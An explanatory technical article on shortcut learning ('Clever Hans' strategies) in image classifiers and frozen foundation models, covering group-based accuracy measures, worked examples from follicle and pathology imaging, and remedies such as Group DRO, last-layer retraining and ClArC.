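# Shortcut learning in foundation models, and how to correct it without group labels or gradient-based search

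## What is a Clever Hans strategy, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

A Clever Hans strategy is a decision rule that gets right answers by relying on a cue that happens to accompany them. In machine learning, the name applies mainly to classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs such as photographs into classes. A classifier that uses such a rule can score very well in tests but fail as soon as the cue disappears, a practical concern in fields like medical imaging. Researchers also call this problem shortcut learning.

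Clever Hans strategies are named after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, showed to German audiences in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof, and in 1904 an official commission found no trick behind the performance. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained it in *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907. He varied two things that the public shows had kept constant, whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see him. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not. Without knowing it, the questioner tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed at the last one, and the horse stopped on that signal. Pfungst never managed the converse test of getting a wrong answer from Hans by faking the signal.

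Both tests are easy to run on an image classifier. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses with excellent accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They computed heatmaps of the pixels behind each decision, and for some horse pictures these highlighted a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". The pictures came from Flickr, where horse photographs often had a copyright mark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the challenge nor its participants noticed this for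 many years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a deep neural network on the same pictures. It barely reacted to the tag, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the blank padding that preprocessing had added at the image borders. Finding little reliance on one suspected cue therefore did not rule out reliance on others.

### Terms

A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link in the training data between a label and a feature that does not determine the label, such as the link between "horse" and the tag. That feature is called the *confounder*, or spurious feature. (Statisticians reserve "confounder" for a common cause of two variables, but researchers who study shortcuts use it more loosely.) The *causal feature* is the one that defines the class and should be used by the classifier, here the animal. A *shortcut*, or Clever Hans strategy, relies on the confounder and is right only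 while the correlation holds.

Many classifiers today start from a *foundation model*, a large model that its developers pretrained on broad data and that others reuse for many tasks. CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and text, is one example, and UNI, for microscope images of tissue, is another. For image classification the useful part is the encoder, which turns an image x into a list of numbers z, its *embedding*. A *frozen* encoder keeps its weights unchanged while someone builds a classifier on top. The simplest such classifier is a *linear probe*. It computes a score

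s = w · z + b

and picks one class if s is positive and the other if it is negative. Training adjusts only the weights w and the offset b.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, worked with linear probes, but they ran their correction experiments mainly on a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, which they trained from scratch. Findings about one kind of model may not hold for the other, because a network trained from scratch can build a shortcut into its features as well as its final layer, whereas a probe can only weight the features that the frozen encoder supplies.

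### Four groups and four measures

In a problem with two classes and a confounder with two values, every example belongs to one of four *groups*, one for each combination of class and confounder value. A *group label* records which group an example belongs to. When the spurious correlation is strong, most examples fall in the two groups where the confounder predicts the right class. The two small groups where it predicts the wrong class are called the minority groups.

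Write n₁ to n₄ for the numbers of examples in the groups and a₁ to a₄ for the classifier's accuracy on each. The usual score is average accuracy over all examples:

Average accuracy = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + n₃a₃ + n₄a₄) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)

Large groups dominate it. Two other measures, which Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report side by side, ignore group size:

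Worst-group accuracy = the smallest of a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄

Average group accuracy (AGA) = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

AGA is the accuracy one would expect on a test set with equally many examples from every group. To judge a correction, Bender and colleagues (in the 2026 paper) ask how much of the distance to a perfect AGA it closes:

Gain = 100% × (AGA after − AGA before) / (100% − AGA before)

A rise from 50% to 75% is therefore a Gain of 50%, and so is a rise from 90% to 95%. This makes improvements comparable across starting points of different difficulty, but it also makes small absolute changes look large when the classifier was already good. The formula also assumes that 100% is attainable, which is doubtful when the labels contain errors.

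### A worked case: follicles

Ovarian follicles, the structures in which egg cells mature, provide a naturally occurring example. Toxicologists count them in rat tissue to learn whether a chemical harms fertility, and must distinguish "primordial" follicles from "growing" ones. The stage is defined by the number of layers of granulosa cells around the egg cell, with one layer in a primordial follicle and more in a growing one. Growing follicles also tend to be bigger, but size does not define the stage.

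In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) began with a follicle detector from their industry partner that had high test accuracy. Heatmaps did not show the detector using the cell layers, nor did they reveal what it used instead. The researchers then trained a classifier on masked images of single follicles and generated counterfactuals for it, which are versions of an image changed until the classifier's answer flips. To change the answer from primordial to growing, the procedure made the follicle larger and left its cell layers unchanged.

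The later dataset in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) has 1,507 images: 776 small primordial follicles, 459 big growing ones, 155 big primordial and 117 small growing. A classifier that used only size, labelling small follicles primordial and big ones growing, would be right on the first two groups (1,235 images, or about 82%) and wrong on the other 272 images. The table compares this rule with three hypothetical corrected classifiers, with all figures in per cent.

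| Classifier | Small primordial | Big growing | Big primordial | Small growing | Average accuracy | Worst group | AGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 0 | 50 |
| Half right in both minority groups | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 91 | 50 | 75 |
| One minority group solved | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 75 |
| Equally good everywhere | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

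All three corrections have a Gain of 50%, but they are not equally good. The one with the highest average accuracy still fails on every small growing follicle, which AGA alone would not show. The classifier in the last row no longer depends on size, but its average accuracy is seven points below that of the shortcut, so a developer who chose between the two by average accuracy would keep the shortcut.

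Size is real evidence of a typical follicle's stage, unlike a copyright tag on a photograph. But the count is meant to detect a chemical's effect, and a chemical that changed the size of follicles without changing their cell layers would wrongly shift a size-based classifier's count.

### Three datasets and the strength of their correlation

Three other datasets recur in research on correcting shortcuts.

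*Square* is a synthetic dataset in which each image shows a small square on a plain background. The class depends on whether the square is dark or bright. The confounder is the brightness of the background, which covers far more of the image than the square does.

The task in *CelebA-Blond* is to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities' faces. The confounder is the person's recorded sex, because the dataset contains few blond men.

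*Camelyon17* consists of microscope images of tissue, and the task is to detect breast cancer metastases. The confounder is the hospital that supplied the slide. The staining is pinker in slides from one hospital and more purple in slides from the other.

In all three, researchers select training images to strengthen the correlation, and they state its strength in two ways. In their main version, Delzer and Bender make the confounder agree with the label in 98% of images, so the four groups make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the data. The 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues instead gives a correlation of 0.96, which is equivalent. If the label and confounder are each coded as +1 or −1, with both values equally common, each has mean zero and variance one, so their correlation is the average of their product. That product is +1 where they agree and −1 where they do not, so 98% agreement gives a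 correlation of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. In general, a share p of agreement gives a correlation of 2p − 1.

The results bear the match out. For the uncorrected classifiers both papers report an AGA of 51.1% on Square, 72.7% on CelebA-Blond and 55.3% on Camelyon17. Figures identical to the decimal suggest the same trained classifiers, and the papers share two authors, so neither should count as independent confirmation of the other. (On the follicles the two baselines differ, 65.9% in the 2025 paper and 72.5% in Delzer and Bender.)

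The conversion requires balanced data. Delzer and Bender also use an asymmetric version in which only one of the two classes has a rare group, and there the correlation has a magnitude of about 0.55. In the 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues, the hospital predicts the label in every Camelyon17 training image, so the correlation is 1 and the minority groups are empty. The 2025 and 2026 results on that dataset therefore come from problems of different difficulty. For the follicles, the group counts give a natural correlation of about 0.62, which nobody strengthened, while most of the benchmark evidence concerns considerably stronger shortcuts.

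### How a validation set hides the fault

Developers usually split one collection of data into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a validation set, which they use to choose between versions of it. A random split gives both sets nearly the same proportions. If size agrees with stage in 82% of the training follicles, it does so in about 82% of the validation follicles too, so the size rule scores about as well on new images as on the training images. Good validation accuracy therefore shows that the classifier has not merely memorised its examples, but not which of two features that nearly always occur together it has used. A test set from the same collection has the same limitation. Von Osten's audiences were in a similar position, since the questioner normally knew the answer and stood in plain sight.

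Delzer and Bender measured how large this effect can be. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-18 on 800 images and validated it on 200, with 98% agreement between confounder and label. They tested each model on a much larger set; the test sets for Square and Camelyon17 contained equally many images from each group.

| Dataset | Validation: average accuracy | Validation: AGA | Test: AGA | Test: worst group |
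|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 97.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| CelebA-Blond | 92.0% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 99.0% | 75.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |

On Square, the classifier got 195 of 200 validation images right. The two minority groups had only two images each, so the classifier could have missed all four and one image from a large group. It could therefore score 97.5% while relying almost entirely on the background. The problem is milder on CelebA-Blond, perhaps because a person's sex is a more complicated visual cue than a bright background.

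A developer with group labels would have seen the problem on Square by checking AGA on the validation set, but the same check would have been misleading on Camelyon17. There, the classifier made two mistakes in 200, both in the same minority group, and got both images in the other minority group right. Its validation AGA was therefore 75.0%, about 20 points higher than its AGA on the large test set. With two images in a group, changing one answer moves that group's accuracy by 50 points and the AGA by 12.5, so AGA is nearly useless for choosing between classifiers at this sample size.

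Checking accuracy on the training images group by group does not reveal the shortcut either. On all three datasets, the classifiers reached 100% training accuracy in every group, including the minority groups. Each minority group had only eight training images, so a network can memorise those and use the shortcut for the rest.

The fault shows up in a test where the confounder no longer predicts the label and each group has enough images to measure accuracy reliably. Delzer and Bender could build such tests for Square and Camelyon17 because they already knew the confounder and had a label for it on every image. Blond men are scarce in CelebA-Blond, so even with 20,260 test images, the smallest group had only 165.

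## How can a frozen foundation model be right for the wrong reasons?

A linear probe can use only the features its frozen encoder learned in pretraining, usually from images the probe's developer has never seen and for a goal unrelated to metastases or hair colour. A shortcut can therefore arise in the probe or in the encoder, but many remedies change only the probe.

### Probe faults and encoder faults

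In a *probe fault*, the embedding contains both the causal feature and the confounder, and the probe gives weight to the confounder because it helps predict the label in the skewed training data. In an *encoder fault*, the embedding represents the confounder strongly and the causal feature weakly or not at all. This affects every classifier built on that encoder, including those for tasks nobody had in mind during pretraining.

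A small calculation shows how one fault shades into the other. Suppose the embedding consists of only two numbers,

z = (αc, βk)

where c is the causal feature and always equals the label (+1 or −1), k is the confounder (also +1 or −1), and α and β are the strengths with which the encoder represents them. A probe with weights u and v computes the score s = uαc + vβk. Suppose also that the confounder agrees with the label in every training image, and that training finds the smallest weights (the smallest u² + v²) that give each training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Those weights are proportional to α and β, so

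s is proportional to α²c + β²k

When c and k disagree, the probe's prediction depends on which of α² and β² is larger. If the encoder represents staining twice as strongly as tumour tissue, staining has four times the influence, and the probe misclassifies every image where the two disagree. With the strengths reversed, the probe classifies all of these images correctly, even though it learned from the same completely confounded data.

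If a few minority images are added to the training set, the smallest weights that fit both kinds of image are u = 1/α and v = 0, so the probe ignores the confounder, however weak the causal feature is. Real probes behave less well. An embedding has hundreds of coordinates or more, so a probe can fit a handful of minority images using accidental details of those images. Developers also tend to penalise large weights or stop training early, and both practices favour a strongly represented confounder because a weak causal feature needs a large weight. If α is zero, no choice of weights helps.

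Rebalancing the groups or retraining the probe on counterfactual images changes only u and v, so it can fix a faulty probe but can't recover a causal feature that the encoder has discarded. Deleting the confounder's direction from the embedding lowers β but leaves α unchanged. Raising α requires changing or replacing the encoder. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten tissue-image encoders. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) instead train a small add-on to the encoder on heavily altered images, and they report fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the models that use it.

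One can find out which fault is present by training another probe on the same embeddings, using an equal number of images from each group. If that probe does well in all groups, the encoder already represented the causal feature. This check requires group labels, which developers often lack.

### Why training settles on the easier cue

Some cues are easier to extract because they are bigger. In the Square dataset, Bender and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the number of pixels the background covers. The calculation above helps explain why. For a linear classifier that works directly on pixels, the squared strength of a brightness cue is proportional to its area, so a background with ten times the area of the square has ten times the influence when the two are perfectly correlated. The square also moves from image to image, which makes its brightness even harder to extract.

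Other cues are easier because they take less computation. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a result about this for a small artificial problem. Each input is a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, all +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂

which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. (This is the "exclusive or", or XOR, function.) Neither x₁ nor x₂ has any correlation with the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third number, x₃, is the confounder. It agrees with the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples, so the 98% agreement of the earlier benchmarks would be λ = 0.02. The remaining numbers are noise.

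The network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts both layers after each fresh batch of examples, so the network cannot succeed by memorising old ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar track the weights during training. In a very brief first phase, each hidden unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. Growth slows once the network classifies the majority examples correctly by a wide margin, because such examples contribute little to further updates. Since they make up nearly all of the data, little pressure remains to learn the product x₁x₂.

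As d grows, the network's accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on the majority examples and zero on the minority examples. This happens even though the network sees about as many examples as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR if x₃ were absent. The shortcut, which the network learns early, therefore also keeps it from learning the real rule in the time available.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem assumes an extreme correlation, in addition to conditions on the network's width, starting weights, learning rate and batch size. λ must be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share shrinks toward zero as the inputs get longer. Only the last phase of the proof needs this assumption. For a constant λ, they offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR as well, while keeping the shortcut in a separate set of hidden units. Deep Feature Reweighting,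 a popular remedy that retrains only a network's last layer on balanced groups, relies on the network having learned both features. According to LaBonte and Muthukumar, this condition has so far lacked a theoretical justification.

The proof concerns a network that learns from labels, so it doesn't directly apply to a frozen foundation model, whose pretraining seldom involves the labels of the later task. The proof is closer to the case of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. But the same toy problem shows how an encoder can be at fault. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ equals their product, so a linear probe on the raw numbers can only use x₃. With balanced groups, that probe would do no better than guessing. It could solve the problem if an encoder supplied x₁x₂ as one of its coordinates.

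### What unsupervised encoders treat as similar

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about encoders themselves. It studies four image encoders trained without class labels. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to give similar embeddings to two versions of the same image, altered by cropping and colour changes. CLIP learns to match images with texts from the internet. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. All four use the same basic architecture, a ResNet-50, and the paper compares them with a ResNet-50 trained on class labels.

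An encoder predicts no class to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained its similarity judgements. The similarity of two images x and x′ is the dot product of their embeddings, which is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. They traced this similarity back to the images with a method called BiLRP. It uses an existing technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and assigns each part of an image a share of each embedding coordinate's value. BiLRP does this for both images, multiplies the shares for every pair of parts, one from each image, and sums over all coordinates. The result is a set of links between regions of the two images, the strongest of which join the regions that contribute most to the similarity.

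For two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the links joined text printed on the images. For two images of garbage trucks, CLIP's links joined a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins matched the trucks. For pictures of fish, all three general-purpose encoders responded to the people in them and hardly at all to the fish, and CLIP responded mostly to faces.

Kauffmann and colleagues trace these cues to the pretraining methods. A person in the middle of a photograph tends to remain after cropping, so SimCLR and BarlowTwins can match two crops by the person alone. Text and faces help CLIP find the right caption. Encoders with similar training goals picked up similar cues, which fits this explanation well, but the researchers did not test it by retraining the encoders with different goals.

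To measure the damage, they then trained linear classifiers on top of each encoder for eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They retested the truck classifiers after inserting a logo into every image, and the fish classifiers on images with people in them, rebalanced so that each class counted equally. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

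| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is more convincing than the fish result. The researchers changed only the logo, and CLIP alone lost much accuracy, as one would expect from BiLRP. The fish images with people may differ from the rest in other ways, such as showing dead fish out of water. The network trained on labels also lost two points on them, so perhaps only the additional loss, 1.6 points for SimCLR and 5.5 for BarlowTwins, reflects a weakness particular to the encoder.

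These figures also limit how severe the encoder fault can be. A linear classifier on BarlowTwins still named the right fish out of sixteen in about three quarters of the images with people, where guessing would succeed about 6% of the time, so the embedding must still contain information about the fish. The "suppression of fish features" that Kauffmann and colleagues describe is therefore only partial. BiLRP shows that the fish features contribute little to overall similarity. In the terms used above, α is small and β is large, but α is well above zero, so a better probe could still help.

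The medical case combines both faults. The researchers merged 2,597 older X-rays of patients without COVID-19, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with a GitHub collection of 342 positive and 193 negative images. They trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings, and its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was only 75.2%. It misclassified ten of the 25 healthy GitHub patients as ill, or 40%, which is a rough estimate given so few patients. Text on the X-rays is a plausible cause, given the BiLRP links. But every positive training image came from GitHub and almost every negative one came from the NIH, so the source matched the diagnosis for 94% of the training set. A probe on a much better encoder might have learned the same shortcut from such data.

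To repair CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels in an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on the trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original images (85.2%). They favor such corrections because a repaired encoder can be used for all later tasks, whereas probes must be repaired one by one. But a cue that misleads a truck classifier may be necessary for another task. For example, losing the text channels would hurt a street-sign classifier built on the pruned CLIP.

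The paper also covers anomaly detectors, which learn from flawless products and flag anything unusual. One detector, D2Neighbors, compares the pixels of a new image with those of the training images. It relied partly on fine-grained noise left by the way the images had been shrunk. When the researchers switched to a better shrinking method, the noise disappeared and the share of defects D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector built on a fixed pretrained network, also got worse, and its F1 score (which falls with both missed defects and false alarms) dropped from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the input before detection brought both detectors back to at least their original level. Kauffmann and colleagues present their paper as the first to show Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning, but only their evidence on encoders is new, because *The Clever Hans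 Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such effects in every anomaly detector it examined.

### The hospital in the embedding

Pathology encoders are a harder test, because the confounder occurs naturally and a mistake could harm a patient. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, leaving a visible signature on every slide. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues measured how much of this signature ends up in the embeddings of 20 pathology models. Their benchmark, PathoROB, has about 100,000 small image patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes. They balanced the data so that centre and class could be compared fairly, then trained linear probes to predict each from the embeddings. The probes identified the centre of held-out patches with 88% to 98% accuracy, depending on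 the model.

High accuracy in that test does not show that a cancer classifier uses the hospital, because two probes can rely on different directions in the same embeddings. So the researchers also looked at how each model arranges its embeddings. On the Camelyon data, a map of Phikon-v2's embeddings split first by hospital, while a map of Virchow2's split first into tumour and normal tissue, then by hospital. A training set in which hospital and diagnosis are correlated is much riskier with embeddings arranged like Phikon-v2's.

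The *robustness index* turns this comparison into a number. In the simple version that *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) describes, one takes the images whose embeddings lie nearest to a given image and computes

robustness index = neighbours of the same class / neighbours from the same centre

If 20 of the 25 nearest neighbours have the same cancer type and 16 come from the same hospital, the index is 20/16, or 1.25. Neighbours that match on both are counted in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio understates how far one influence outweighs the other.

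An earlier study of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), introduced the index and found only Virchow2 above one. In the other nine, an image's 50 nearest neighbours matched its hospital at least as often as its cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark paper on prostate cancer, attributes the classification errors in that study to images of a different class from the same hospital. This is better evidence of a shortcut in use than the hospital probes are, because it links the hospital signature to actual mistakes. PANDA-PLUS-Bench also reports later scores for the 20 models in PathoROB, which range from 0.463 to 0.877, with none fully robust. The two studies used different models and data, so their scores are not directly comparable.

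Kömen and colleagues also describe a case in which the signature led a classifier to confidently label a clearly malignant patch as normal, because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue. The example shows that such an error can happen, but not how often it would happen in a clinic, where a pathologist would see many patches from the same slide.

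They tried to correct the models without retraining them, by recolouring the images to a common standard and by removing differences between hospitals from the embeddings. Both steps lower β in the earlier calculation. The steps substantially reduced the errors, according to BIFOLD, but even together they did not eliminate the drop in performance across centres. Some of the remaining drop may be due to real differences between patients at different hospitals, which no correction for staining should remove.

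Several of these studies share authors, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests. Edwin de Jong worked on both studies of the robustness index, and Klaus-Robert Müller of TU Berlin is an author of PathoROB, of the paper by Kauffmann and colleagues and of the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues. The Berlin company Aignostics, which took part in PathoROB, also uses the benchmark to promote its own model, Atlas 2. However, the data and code are public, and other developers have begun to report PathoROB scores for their models. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied a different measure to 20 models and found similar rankings across three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90. Robustness therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of an encoder, and a developer can consider it before training any probe.

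### Does a larger or better encoder help?

Bender and colleagues write that neither scale nor self-supervised training (learning from unlabelled data) inherently solves the problem of spurious correlations. That is true of every model discussed so far, but scale may still reduce the problem, and in pathology it probably does. BIFOLD reports that larger models with more diverse training data did best on PathoROB, and PANDA-PLUS-Bench reports a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* gives a sensible reason to expect this. The pretraining slides come from many laboratories, so an encoder is trained on the same kinds of tissue under many stains. But the same paper cites an independent clinical benchmark in which performance still varied appreciably between sites.

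Twenty models are too few to separate the effects of the amount of data, its variety and the size of the model, since larger projects tend to have more of all three. A model does not have to be large to be robust, however. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, describes H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, which beat larger models on measures of robustness to differences in staining and scanners.

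The goal of pretraining seems to matter at least as much. Kauffmann and colleagues compared encoders of the same architecture, and CLIP had the best accuracy on trucks but lost the most when logos appeared. Yet in PathoROB, the models that learned from both images and text were among the most robust. The content of the texts could explain both results, though nobody has tested this directly. Matching images to text strengthens whatever the texts describe. Pathologists describe the tissue in their reports and have little reason to mention its shade of pink, while captions on the internet may well repeat the words on the side of a truck.

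*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* provides the most encouraging evidence. This controlled experiment tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours while varying the stains and scanners. The foundation models, particularly UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, were robust to these changes, and more so when the training set included a small number of slides with varied stains. A few slides could help this much only if the encoders already represented the tumours well. The fault they corrected therefore seems to have been in the probe, where faults are easier to fix.

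Research on language models has found similar results, although those models are fine-tuned in full for the task rather than frozen. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested BERT and its more extensively pretrained successor, RoBERTa, after both had been trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. The training data contains cues that correlate with the answer, such as the word "never", which is associated with contradictions. The researchers had a language model remove such cues from a text while preserving its meaning, then checked whether the classifier's answer changed. BERT depended on nine of the ten cues tested and RoBERTa on six. Better pretraining reduced the number of shortcuts but did not eliminate them, at least in this one pair of models.

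Ravuru and Srivastava also criticise SpurLens, a 2025 method by Hosseini and colleagues for finding spurious cues in multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. SpurLens compares a model's accuracy on images where a cue is naturally present with its accuracy on images where the cue is absent. Ravuru and Srivastava object that the two sets of images may differ in other ways, so the comparison measures a correlation and not the cue's own effect. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the fish with people in the study by Kauffmann and colleagues. Inserting a logo or editing out a word avoids this problem.

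Strong pretrained models for robot control can still fail much more often when irrelevant objects are present. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) adapted four robot models to simulated tasks, then scattered three to five irrelevant objects on the table. On a stacking task, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 94% to 61%, and that of Motus, the most robust model, fell from 95% to 72%. Clutter may make the task harder in itself, but it cannot explain most of π0.5's loss, because π0.5 succeeded 88% of the time on the same cluttered tables after they trained it to direct its attention to the robot and the relevant objects. Even on the familiar, uncluttered tables, where the original π0.5 usually succeeded, its attention had barely overlapped with the regions that a human expert marked as relevant.

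## What do the standard remedies need group labels for, and why are the labels often missing?

Once developers know which cue a classifier is misusing, they can choose among established remedies such as Group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. All four use group labels, but they differ in how many they need and at what stage they use them.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to minimise the average of a loss ℓ, which measures how wrong the model is on one example. If two groups make up 98% of the data, they dominate that average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or *Group DRO*, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

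min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here E_g is the average over the examples (x, y) in group g. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) derives this objective from the broader goal of doing well on any dataset that mixes the same groups in different proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the worst group's loss.

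During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. Whenever it draws an example, it raises the weight of that example's group, by more if the loss is high, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then scales the model's update by the group's weight, so groups on which the model does badly have more influence on training. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

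This objective is not enough on its own, because a large network can memorise every training example. All the group losses are then close to zero, and minimising the largest does no more to help the worst group than minimising the average. On the CelebA hair-colour task, Group DRO with standard settings had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights heavily or by stopping training early. With the heavy penalty, Group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

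They also add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, because memorisation harms accuracy most on small groups. With groups of 392 and 8 images, the added term is seven times larger for the smaller group.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example because it uses the labels to determine which group's weight to raise. It also needs group labels on the validation set, where developers use worst-group accuracy to choose the penalty and the stopping point. The finished model needs no group labels to make predictions.

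### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is based on the finding that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the causal feature too. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) demonstrates this on Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on images in which bird and background matched 95% of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. On test images with a plain grey background, this rose to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. So the network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

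DFR first trains a network on all the training data in the usual way, then replaces its last layer with a new one trained on a balanced set. This set contains every example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. In the main version, the balanced set comes from the validation data, and DFR averages the weights from ten random balanced subsets. It also applies a penalty that sets many weights to zero, because there are few images compared with features. DFR uses half of the validation data to choose the strength of the penalty, then does a final fit on all of it. It therefore needs no group labels on the training set, but it uses those on the validation set for both fitting and tuning.

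For a frozen foundation model, DFR amounts to training a linear probe on balanced groups, so it can correct only a probe fault. But an earlier layer may still contain a causal feature that the embedding lacks. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks can discard key attributes towards the last layer. They retrained the classifier on features selected from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

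A balanced set can also be made without group labels. In another DFR experiment, researchers retrained the last layer of an ImageNet model on composite pictures that showed objects against random backgrounds. Afterwards, the model relied less on backgrounds and lost only a little accuracy on ordinary photographs. This method required no background labels, but someone had to know that backgrounds were the problem and cut out the objects.

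### Removing a direction

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC treat the confounder as a direction in the network's internal activations. (ClArC stands for Class Artifact Compensation, and an artefact is a confounder such as a watermark.) Let a be an image's activations at a chosen layer, which for a linear probe is the embedding. The developer collects images of one class, some with the artefact and some without, and averages the activations of each set. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the direction v.

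Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, recommend an equivalent formula instead of training a linear classifier to separate the two sets, which is more common. They inserted artefacts into images so that they could measure the true direction. On one network, the formula's estimate had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true direction (1 would be perfect), while the classifiers' estimates stayed below 0.6.

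*P-ClArC*, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced, then changes the activations of every image to

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · m)v

where m is the average activation of the images without the artefact. This gives all images the same value along v, so the later layers can no longer use v to tell them apart. For a linear probe, the result is the same as replacing the weights w with w − (w · v)v and adjusting the offset.

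*RR-ClArC*, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, leaves the activations alone and retrains the layers that follow. It adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

L = L_class + λ(∇f(a) · v)²

The gradient ∇f(a) measures how small changes in the activations affect the output, so the penalty is large when moving the activations along v changes the output a lot. For a linear probe, the gradient is w and the penalty is λ(w · v)². A very large λ therefore forces w to be perpendicular to v, as P-ClArC does directly, but RR-ClArC lets the other weights adapt at the same time. RR-ClArC can also apply the penalty to only one class, which helps when a cue is misleading for that class but legitimate for another.

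Both methods need one label per image. Labelling an image is less work than drawing a mask around the artefact, which some earlier methods required, and it also works for cues with no definite location, such as a change in brightness.

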